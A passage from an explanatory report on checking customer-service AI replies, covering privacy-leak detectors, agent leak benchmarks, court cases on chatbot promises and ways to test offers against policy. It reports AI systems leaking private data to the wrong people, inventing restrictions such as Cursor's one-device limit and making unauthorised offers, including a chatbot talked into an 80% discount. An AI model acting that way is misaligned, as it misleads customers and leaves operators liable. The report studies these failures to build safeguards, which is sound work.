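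Detection rates varied widely by language. For card, social security and tax numbers together, Hsu and Berlin's detector found all the English examples and 99% of the German ones, but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's detector found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi.

A detector can also score higher when the test data resembles its training data. NVIDIA's detector found 98% of social security numbers in another test set, Nemotron, which is twice its result in the table, but it had trained on examples from the same collection.

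Measured recall depends just as much on the labels. The figures in the table use labels that a language model wrote from Hsu and Berlin's definitions. Their detector's recall on social security numbers falls from 92% to 24% under the test set's original labels, with no change to the detector or the text. For example, the original labels treat the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. A buyer who sees a recall figure should ask what the testers counted as personal data.

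The 12 types don't include names, street addresses or facts about someone's health, so this detector would miss 14 Mill Lane. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, with 51 types of data in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as a person's religion, medical condition or date of birth, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

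The test text was synthetic, and Vats and colleagues caution that it may state religion or illness more plainly than real people do. Only 40 of the 1,000 records were in English, so the results may also understate how well Presidio works on English text. Even so, an operator who relies on patterns should assume they will miss most statements about someone's beliefs or health.

### Confidential text with no fixed form

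Some confidential material is not about a person. The shop's staff handbook might contain this sentence: "Managers may approve a goodwill refund of up to $150 without asking finance." Customers who knew this would probably ask for the full $150. A personal-data recogniser would not mark anything in the sentence.

If the operator has the document, it can fingerprint the text. Software splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a hash of each run. It then hashes each candidate reply the same way and counts the matches. The handbook sentence has 13 words, which make nine runs. If the model writes, "Our managers may approve a goodwill refund of up to $150," six of the nine runs match, and the check can withhold the reply.

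If the model writes, "A manager can sign off up to $150 as a gesture of goodwill," no run matches, although the reply reveals the same limit. Fingerprints also miss translations and facts too short to fill a run, such as a launch date. They wrongly flag standard wording that appears in both confidential and public documents, such as a returns notice. The operator can prevent many of these false alarms by deleting any hash that also occurs in its public pages. It should set the threshold by the length of the copied passage, since one sentence is a tiny share of a 300-page handbook but may contain the confidential fact.

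The same method can find text copied from the system prompt. If the prompt also contains text the assistant is supposed to quote, such as the returns policy, the operator can avoid false alarms by keeping that text separate and fingerprinting only the private instructions.

Embedding similarity can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

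similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. A result near 1 means the two passages are close in meaning. The "gesture of goodwill" sentence would probably score high against the handbook. But "You can ask a manager about a goodwill refund," which any customer may read, might also score high, because embeddings capture the topic better than the detail that makes a sentence confidential. Replacing $150 with $50 may barely change the score. Averaging over a long reply can also hide a single leaked sentence, so the check should compare sentences one at a time.

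IBM's *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It first uses embeddings to narrow a large collection to the closest passages, then compares the wording directly. This saves computing time and should remove many false alarms from passages that only share a topic. But the second stage looks for verbatim or nearly verbatim copying, so it would also discard paraphrases that the first stage found. To catch those, an operator could have a model judge compare the passages instead. The system also needs its own copy of the protected text, which the operator must secure.

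DeLuca and colleagues have detectors report what they find and a separate policy manager decide whether to release, mask or block the text. An operator could use the same division to take account of the reader, because a shop manager needs the handbook sentence that a customer must not see.

### SafeGPT: checks on both sides of the model

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods for companies whose employees use an outside language model. Its main concern is employees pasting a customer's details or an API key into a prompt, so most of its privacy protection applies to prompts. The system uses patterns to find data in fixed formats, named-entity recognition to find customer and project names, and a similarity search to compare the prompt with a map of the company's internal documents. Depending on the risk, it blocks the prompt, asks the employee to confirm,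 or replaces the sensitive part with a placeholder.

Classifiers check the system's replies for bias, harmful content and breaches of company policy. The system rewrites or regenerates a bad reply and passes it to a person if that fails. Later training uses employees' feedback.

The paper's introduction claims 92% precision and 87% recall, but its detailed results are weaker. All of them come from synthetic test sets that together hold only about 225 prompts:

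- **Personal data.** SafeGPT caught 42 of 60 prompts with personal data and raised no false alarms. Patterns alone caught 40.
- **Company scenarios.** It caught 15 of 22 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 22 of 28 harmless ones. Patterns alone caught the same number with 14 false alarms, and a keyword list caught all 22 unsafe prompts, also with 14 false alarms.
- **Policy violations.** It caught all 45, while the simpler methods caught none.

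Across the three sets, these counts give about 82% precision and 80% recall. Desai and colleagues say the false alarms in the company scenarios came from the map of internal documents, which flagged project names in harmless sentences.

SafeGPT caught 9 of the 60 prompts with personal data when only its output checks were on. This is weak evidence against output checks in general, because SafeGPT's output classifiers were built mainly for other problems. The tests also don't vary the reader, so they can't show whether SafeGPT would let Dana see her own address but hide it from someone else.

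### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting in which people shared it, not on whether it is secret. Her theory explains why the reader matters. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

The theory describes each movement of information, or flow, by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information concerns), the type of information, and the terms of transfer. Nissenbaum calls these terms the "transmission principle". A change in any one of them can turn a proper disclosure into a breach. For Dana's address, the flows might look like this:

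| Element | Dana asks | A stranger asks | The courier asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Recipient | Dana | The stranger | The courier |
| Subject | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Type | Home address | Home address | Home address |
| Terms | To confirm her order | None that Dana accepted | Only to deliver this parcel |
| Verdict | Release | Withhold | Release |

An output check needs the facts listed in the table. The reply may show the type and sometimes the subject. The recipient has to come from the login system, and the terms have to come from a policy or from something the subject agreed to.

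The theory does not supply the policy. Someone at a clinic, for example, has to decide which nurse may open a patient's record because, as Thornton and colleagues point out, American health-privacy law limits who may see the record but does not specify which nurse.

### What happens when models apply it?

Without such a check, AI agents often send information to the wrong person. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, an HR employee asks for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra found a background check in the files and included it, though the manager did not need it.

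The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent toolkit. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the test included only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so being good at them did not prevent leaks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) also found no connection between completing tasks and avoiding leaks in 15 agents that operate a computer.

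Pattern matching is best at finding the kinds of data that the agents leaked least. On average, they leaked only 17.1% of card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details.

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned the five elements into a procedure called PrivacyChecker. Before writing its message, the model lists every flow in the task, decides whether each is appropriate and gives a short reason. The team used 493 test cases to compare this procedure with a general instruction to respect privacy. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) later applied PrivacyChecker when an agent tries to send an email. A small local model first rewrites the draft to remove private details, and the check then decides whether the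 email can be sent. The comparison system already had the same check but sent failed drafts back to the original model.

| Experiment | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 to 2.35 out of 3 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary email tasks | 11.4% | 4.0% | 43.0% to 39.6% of tasks fully done |

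Leakage fell by more than half in each experiment, with a modest loss of usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also found that asking models to reason about contextual integrity reduced both leakage and helpfulness. In the email tests, rewriting raised the share of tasks at least partly done from 85.2% to 92.6%, but fewer emails were complete. When the requests pressed for exact figures or original records, 18.8% of the emails still leaked something, down from 28.2%. Cai and colleagues had only 149 tasks, and they used the same model, with different instructions, to run the check and to measure the leaks, so it may have missed the same leaks both times.

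In the two tests by Wang and colleagues in the table, PrivacyChecker was part of the prompt given to the model that wrote the message. The team also tried it as a separate tool that reviews each draft before it is sent, which is closer to an output check. With OpenAI's o3 model and working Gmail and Notion tools, leakage fell from 26.3% to 5.3%.

A separate check has an advantage because models can leak information even after correctly identifying it as private. In the team's analysis of failures, a model given only the general privacy instruction recognised private information 98% of the time when asked, yet leaked some in a third of cases. Even with PrivacyChecker in the prompt, 11 of DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks came after the model had correctly decided to withhold the information. Software that enforces the model's verdict could stop these leaks, but not the 18 cases in which the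 model judged a bad disclosure to be acceptable.

Giving a model correct facts also helps. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct list of flows instead of asking it to work them out, leakage fell from 8.3% to 4.3%. An operator's own systems can supply some of these facts, such as the reader's identity and the owner of each record.

### Can a model decide who may see what?

Writing permissions for thousands of documents is dull work, and a language model could do it quickly. Thornton and colleagues tested the idea on 105 synthetic clinic documents and 24 imaginary staff and patients. When a person wrote the labels, all 2,520 of the software's access decisions matched the policy. They then had models write the labels and left everything else unchanged.

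The models chose the right level of sensitivity, such as "billing" or "mental health", for 78% to 86% of the documents. They were much worse at listing who should have access, and their lists exactly matched the person's for only 23% to 80% of documents. Depending on the model, the resulting policy released 9 to 64 records that the original policy would have withheld, and refused 26 to 100 legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's policy released the fewest of these records but refused the most legitimate requests.

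One person's labels defined the right answers, and another clinic might have chosen different ones. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

In a separate test on 214 disclosures from American court cases, the most accurate model agreed with the legal result 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that were illegal. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft each document's description while an accountable person approves the list of readers, but they have not yet tested this.

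## When must an organisation honour what its AI promised?

A leaked address does harm as soon as the wrong person reads it, but the cost of an unsupported promise depends on what the organisation has to do afterwards. If the kitchen shop's assistant writes "we'll refund the full $89" and the shop's policy doesn't allow it, the shop may owe the customer the whole amount, a smaller sum or nothing. Courts have decided few such cases, and what the shop owes depends on the country and the kind of claim the customer brings.

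### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

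Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. **Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.** It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
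2. **The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. **Air Canada was negligent.** Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. **Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.** A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. **The reliance caused a loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

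The link did not relieve Air Canada of liability. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers concluded that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. People often retell the case as though the airline itself had called the chatbot a separate legal entity.

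Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Two of the tribunal's sums are out by $10 each.)

The decision is famous, but Mondaq's *Navigating artificial intelligence liability* points out that it does not bind courts. It also rested on limited evidence. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but never supplied the relevant part. Rivers therefore found the defence unproved and did not decide whether such terms could have protected the airline. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman adds that Air Canada could have tried to show how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and that it apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer.

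The decision also does not establish that the chatbot was generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Sookman cites a report in a Canadian Bar Association magazine that the airline had not built it with AI. The reasoning does not depend on the technology, since Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. But the case can't show how a court would judge the care an airline took with a system whose answers nobody wrote in advance.

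### Four routes to liability

Misrepresentation is one of several claims a customer might bring. The details vary between countries, but the main routes look like this:

| Route | What the customer must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Money to make up the loss |
| Contract | An agreement on definite terms, usually with something given in return | The promised benefit or its value |
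| Apparent authority | Conduct by the organisation that made it reasonable to think the AI could agree to this | The promise binds the organisation |
| Consumer-protection law | A misleading statement or unfair practice | An order to stop, a fine or compensation |

**Misrepresentation** offers little to a customer who believed a false statement but did not act on it. If the shop tells her it will refund the kettle, then says an hour later that it won't, she has probably lost nothing by believing the first message. But if she threw the kettle away in the meantime or bought an expensive replacement, she has a loss to claim.

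**Contract** law can bind an organisation that was not careless. Sookman describes a 1972 case in which an American court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. But common-law courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return. A customer who sells a car to a dealer does so, but one who is promised a refund months after buying a kettle may have given nothing for that promise.

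Courts generally ask how a reasonable person would have understood the offer, so a seller can't avoid it by saying that it privately meant something else. But a buyer who knew, or plainly should have known, that the price was a mistake usually can't hold the seller to it. No fixed percentage determines when a price is too low to be believed. A court would consider how far it was below the normal price, what the buyer knew and how the offer came about. The one-dollar price for a Chevrolet Tahoe is an obvious mistake, while 20% off a kettle during a sale would give a customer no reason for suspicion.

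**Apparent authority** comes from the law on agents, people who act for someone else. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa distinguishes it from actual authority, which is what the business has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority depends on what the business has led customers to believe. A shop assistant with a name badge can bind the shop to an ordinary sale even if the manager has privately told her not to. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hoyle (2024) argued that a company gives a chatbot apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on the website, just as it would with a live chat run by staff.

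It's less clear whether a court would apply the doctrine to software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on English law and AI harms in July 2026. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce found no English decision on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. It thought a company might be liable if the company presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or adopted what the chatbot wrote. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the taskforce's consultation left out contract formation. The taskforce's work therefore does not settle whether a chatbot can conclude a sale.

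Authority to answer questions also doesn't cover every deal. Hinojosa retells a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading it to raise the figure, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Hinojosa considers this case easier to resolve than most because of how the customer behaved. Someone who has to press a chatbot for an hour to get a discount has good reason to doubt that the business would agree to it.

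**Consumer-protection law** can apply even if no customer has lost money. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company. Its chatbot had described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had demanded that the company sign a formal undertaking to stop. The company admitted a technical oversight and changed the chatbot so it could no longer make the claim, but refused to sign.

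The court ordered Aesthetify to stop anyway. It treated the chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### BMW Toronto and Cursor

Many disputes never reach a court. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 X3. The dealership's AI chatbot, "Quinn", offered him $27,162.79 by text, the amount he still owed on his car loan. The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot* adds that he then asked for $28,000, and that Quinn said this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 to complete the deal.

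Then an employee phoned to withdraw the offer. Giacomelli says he had not known that Quinn was a chatbot. The dealership valued the car at closer to $20,000, but it reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, the sales manager said that the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealership should pay. BMW Toronto now plans to have only employees make buyback offers and to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

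No court decided the case, so it sets no precedent. Giacomelli's misrepresentation claim would probably have been weak, because the dealership withdrew the offer before he handed over the car. A contract claim looks stronger. The offer was more than a third above the dealership's valuation, but a seller who believed he was texting an employee might not have recognised it as a mistake. His request for $28,000 complicates the contract claim, because a counter-offer normally ends the original offer. A court might have had to decide whether "sounds reasonable" was an acceptance.

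The error would also be hard to catch with a simple check. The figure was a real number from the customer's own loan, so a test that only searched the records for it might have passed the reply.

In April 2025 a user of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, complained of being logged out when switching between computers. The support chatbot, Sam, replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription "as a core security feature", although the company had no such restriction. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, reports that many users on Reddit responded by announcing they were cancelling. A Cursor representative corrected the answer about three hours later, when the story was already spreading.

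Anysphere had no promise to honour, and nobody reported a claim for damages. Sam's reply lost the company customers, though Fisher could not say how many. A check only for generous offers would have let that reply through, so an operator should also have the check compare any restriction in a reply with the actual policy.

Inventing a restriction can break the law too. The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, reminds businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that refund decisions must respect customers' statutory rights as well as the business's own terms. If the kitchen shop were British, a customer with faulty goods would have rights that its 30-day policy could not remove, so a refusal that quoted the policy accurately might still mislead her.

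### Laws and guidance of 2025 and 2026

Recent legislation mostly removes defences and leaves the existing grounds for liability unchanged. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Rivers thought Air Canada was making much the same argument.

It does not make the defendant automatically liable. The customer still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. The kitchen shop could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that the customer would have thrown the kettle away whatever the reply said.

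Utah has a similar rule for the consumer laws that its Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Under the Utah Code, a business can't defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement".

The British guidance, published in March 2026, treats a business as responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA tells businesses to test their agents before deployment, have people regularly review conversations and act quickly when something goes wrong. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the laws it explains are.

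The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) would go further by barring a business from disclaiming liability when its chatbot gives a user materially misleading information that causes a financial loss. The business would not be liable if it corrected the information and substantially repaired the harm within 30 days of learning of it. The companion bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025).

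### Should the organisation always pay?

Hinojosa argues that the business should bear the cost of its chatbot's mistakes because it chose the chatbot, set its limits and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If a business could disclaim these mistakes, it would keep the savings from automation and leave its customers to pay for them.

Some object that the threat of liability will discourage companies from using AI or make them spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa replies that liability encourages them to make their chatbots more accurate and keep people involved. That answers the objection for errors a business can prevent at a reasonable cost. Some errors will remain, and someone has to pay for them. The shop can spread the cost of an occasional $89 refund over all its orders, which a single customer can't do.

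This argument supports making the business pay even when it has been careful. Negligence law doesn't require that, and a Chinese case shows how a careful provider can win. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a man who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus and insisted that it was right. It promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

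The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim in December 2025. It held that the chatbot could not form a legal intention and was not the provider's agent or messenger. It also held that the user could not reasonably treat the promise as the provider's commitment, because such systems are so unpredictable, and that he had not proved a loss. The court thought providers could not, with current technology, check the accuracy of every answer when users may ask about anything.

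The ruling would be less help to the kitchen shop. Its assistant answers a narrow range of questions about the shop's goods and policies, and the shop can check replies against those policies and its order records. A customer also has better reason to believe what a shop's assistant says about refunds than to believe a general chatbot that offers to pay for its own mistakes. The court tied its finding on intention to the specific circumstances, including the lack of evidence that the provider had used the chatbot to communicate a decision to pay compensation.

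### Does having a checker count as reasonable care?

Checking replies before release probably helps an organisation defend a negligence claim, where its precautions matter. The provider in Hangzhou won partly because it could show that it used several layers of guardrails. Air Canada offered no such evidence and lost. Enyo Law expects English courts to ask whether a business had adequate controls, testing and monitoring, and the UK taskforce lists failing to validate AI outputs as one way a professional could be negligent. A court might still find a particular checker insufficient. For example, a checker that catches API keys but never compares refund offers with the returns policy is poor evidence of care about refunds.

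Care matters much less on the other routes. If the shop's assistant made a binding contract, the shop has to keep it even if an excellent checker missed the reply. Aesthetify repaired its chatbot and still faced a court order. Some duties also apply regardless of care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a hospital, which has a duty to treat patients safely and is likely to be liable for harm from an AI even if it was not negligent in using one.

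A checker's log can also serve as evidence. If it records each reply, the checker's verdict and the version of the policy it used, the shop can show what it did to prevent mistakes. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their user warnings for this purpose. But if the checker flagged hundreds of unsupported refund promises and the shop had set it to release them anyway, a customer's lawyer could use those entries to argue that the shop knew about the problem.

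A company gains little by not checking its AI's promises to customers, because courts may attribute the AI's words to the company whether or not anyone reviewed them. Defamation law gives a small reason not to check statements that could damage someone's reputation, since Mishcon de Reya reports that a business is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI's words if someone manually reviews them first.

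### What can a disclaimer achieve?

A warning can affect what a customer may reasonably believe. The court in Hangzhou gave weight to conspicuous notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat. In England, it may also matter whether it was clear that the customer was talking to a chatbot, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law*. A customer who ignores a clear warning might also receive less compensation, since the UK taskforce thinks courts can reduce damages when the claimant was partly to blame.

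A general notice that AI can make mistakes is much weaker protection. A Munich court held Google liable for false statements about companies in its AI search summaries, treating the summaries as Google's own content. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The companies in that case were not customers relying on a promise, so the case is only indirect evidence about refunds. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* similarly argues from English law that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to remove all of a person's responsibility for detailed medical advice they gave for a fee.

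Telling customers that they are talking to an AI is a separate obligation from honouring what the AI promises. Utah Code's *§ 13-77-104* (2026) protects businesses that disclose this clearly, but only from enforcement of the disclosure rule itself. It does not protect a business whose properly labelled chatbot gives a false price.

A disclaimer is more useful if it tells the customer what the assistant has no power to do. The kitchen shop could state beside the chat box, "Our staff approve all refunds and confirm them by email." That gives the customer a specific reason not to treat a chat message as final, and it bears directly on apparent authority. But the assistant's replies must match the notice. The output check should withhold a reply such as "Your refund is approved", because it would give the customer two conflicting statements from the same shop, as Air Canada gave Moffatt.

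## How can a checker tell whether policy supports an offer?

A notice beside the chat box helps only if the replies agree with it, so the check has to recognise an offer and determine whether the shop's policy supports it. It has to cover refunds, prices, discounts, deadlines and eligibility, as well as refusals, because wrongly turning a customer away also misleads them about the shop's terms. Cursor's chatbot misled users about its terms when it invented a one-device limit.

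### Four steps from a sentence to a verdict

1. **Find the statement.** A classifier or model judge picks out each sentence that offers something, quotes a price, sets a condition or refuses a request.
2. **Split it into terms.** Most offers have a benefit, a condition, an amount and a deadline, though a reply may leave some of them out.
3. **Fetch the evidence.** The check needs the policy that governs this kind of offer, and the customer's record for the facts it depends on, such as a delivery date.
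4. **Compare each term with the evidence.** The evidence may support the term, contradict it or be silent.

In the kettle reply, the benefit is a refund and the amount is $89. The order record confirms the price, and the policy covers damage, but its 30-day limit passed four months ago. One contradicted term is enough to fail the offer. (Whether any software can pay the money "today" is a separate test, which depends on the assistant's tools.)

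The same steps would have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares:

| Term | The chatbot's reply | The linked page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A reduced bereavement rate | The airline offers one | Supported |
| Condition | The customer may already have travelled | No requests after the trip | Contradicted |
| Amount | Not stated | – | Nothing to compare |
| Deadline | 90 days from the ticket's issue | Before the trip | Contradicted for anyone who has flown |

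Air Canada did have bereavement fares and the error was in one clause, so a check that treated the reply as a single claim might have passed it. Catching the error would not have required Moffatt's record, because the reply misstated the policy for every customer, and it would not have required a sophisticated search, because the reply linked to the right page.

An offer is harder to check when the policy doesn't cover one of its terms than when the policy contradicts it. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial on building this kind of check, includes a made-up policy that lets staff thank customers for feedback with a small gift, such as a discount. In one test reply, the assistant promises 10% off. The tutorial's data labels this accurate, but the policy gives no amount, so it doesn't establish that 10% is small. An operator who wants to avoid unsupported promises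 should fail an offer if the policy doesn't cover all its terms, and should treat refusals the same way. Cursor had no policy on the number of devices, so a checker that looked only for contradictions could have let the invented limit through.

### Why word lists fail

A cheaper idea is to flag replies that contain words such as "guarantee", "refund" or "free". These invented replies show the problem:

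| Reply | Does the list flag it? | Does it make an offer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket." | No | Yes |
| "Keep the cracked one and we'll send another." | No | Yes |
| "We can't guarantee delivery by Friday." | Yes | No |
| "Would you like a link to our refund policy?" | Yes | No |

Adding "out of pocket" to the list would catch the first reply but miss other ways of saying the same thing. BMW Toronto's chatbot answered a request for $28,000 with "sounds reasonable", a phrase no sensible list would include. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a model judge for service agents, finds the same weakness in another system's rules for an airline policy. Those rules search the conversation for hand-picked keywords and fail when someone words the point differently.

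Simple patterns are still useful for deciding which replies need a slower check. A reply with a currency sign, a percentage or a date probably states a term. But patterns can't be the only way to choose replies, because an offer like "we'll send another" contains none of these.

### Comparing the meaning of two passages

Embedding similarity works well for finding the relevant policy but poorly for checking whether that policy supports a reply. It has the same weakness here as with confidential text, so it can't reliably distinguish a 30-day refund window from a 60-day one. Comparing embeddings takes milliseconds once the software has computed them.

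Natural-language inference (NLI) is closer to what the check needs. An NLI classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels. Entailment means the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction means the two conflict, and neutral means the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

Suppose the premise is "We refund damaged goods reported within 30 days of delivery" and the hypothesis is "This customer can have a refund for her damaged kettle." The right label is neutral, because the premise doesn't give the delivery date. If the check adds "The kettle arrived 150 days ago" to the premise, the right label becomes contradiction. To reach that label, the classifier has to compare 150 with 30 and infer that no refund is due outside the window.

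A small NLI classifier can label a pair of passages in a fraction of a second, which makes it attractive for live chat. But its score on general sentence pairs is a poor guide to how well it handles amounts and dates. An operator can test this by changing one number or condition in each of a few hundred correct replies and counting how many altered replies the classifier still accepts.

### Model judges with the policy in front of them

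A larger language model can read the policy, the conversation and the reply together. In OpenAI's tutorial, GPT-4o scores each sentence of a reply on factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence, and cites the policy line it relied on. A sentence must pass all four tests.

The tutorial's example policy gives a full refund within 30 days of the order, half from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. One example teaches the judge to catch a wrongful denial, in which the assistant refuses any refund because the customer ordered "in the last 60 days". In another, the assistant offers a full refund "because the shirt was ordered in the last 30 days", and the tutorial's model answer gives this full marks even though nobody in the conversation has mentioned the order date. The judge checks that the offer matches the policy but not that the customer qualifies, so it would give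 the same marks if the customer had ordered last year.

OpenAI reports 97% precision and 100% recall for this judge, but its code calculates both figures for accurate replies rather than bad ones. This means 97% of the replies the judge passed were accurate, and it passed practically all the accurate ones. The figures don't show what share of the bad replies it caught. If nearly all the test replies were accurate, a judge that passed everything would have scored almost as well.

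OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the guide to a ready-made judge that first searches a set of documents, gives more useful figures. The test had 300 statements, half of them unsupported, about the finances and business of Microsoft, Oracle and Ford:

| Judge | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Median delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 81% | 79% | 7 seconds | 43 seconds |
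| GPT-5 mini | 81% | 77% | 23 seconds | 59 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 67% | 34 seconds | Almost 9 minutes |

At 95% recall, the default judge wrongly flagged about one good statement in four. These models are old, and company accounts differ from refunds, so a current judge with a short returns policy may do much better. But a customer would notice even the seven-second delay.

The default judge's precision at 80% recall fell from 85% to 72% when the document collection grew from 1 MB to 105 MB. OpenAI explains that searching a large, mixed collection returns passages that resemble the claim but are irrelevant to it. A shop whose returns policy fits on two pages can avoid this problem by giving the judge the whole policy every time.

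The order of the rules can also affect the verdict, though it shouldn't. *LPG* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges that answer without writing out their reasoning shifted by up to 7.4 percentage points when the rules were reordered. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate but took over ten times as long.

A judge must read the facts and apply the rules to them, and a mistake in either step can produce the same wrong verdict. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) separates the two steps. A language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact, and an ordinary program combines the probabilities using written rules. If the model is 95% sure that the reply promises a refund and 90% sure that the deadline has passed, and the program treats the two as independent, the probability of an unsupported promise is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. An operator can then see which fact the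 model got wrong. In the paper's test, a model complied with 22.0% of unsafe requests with no guard, 6.0% with an ordinary judge and 0.5% with the separated design. The test covered harmful requests, so it supports the design but doesn't show how well it would work on refunds.

### Policies translated into logic

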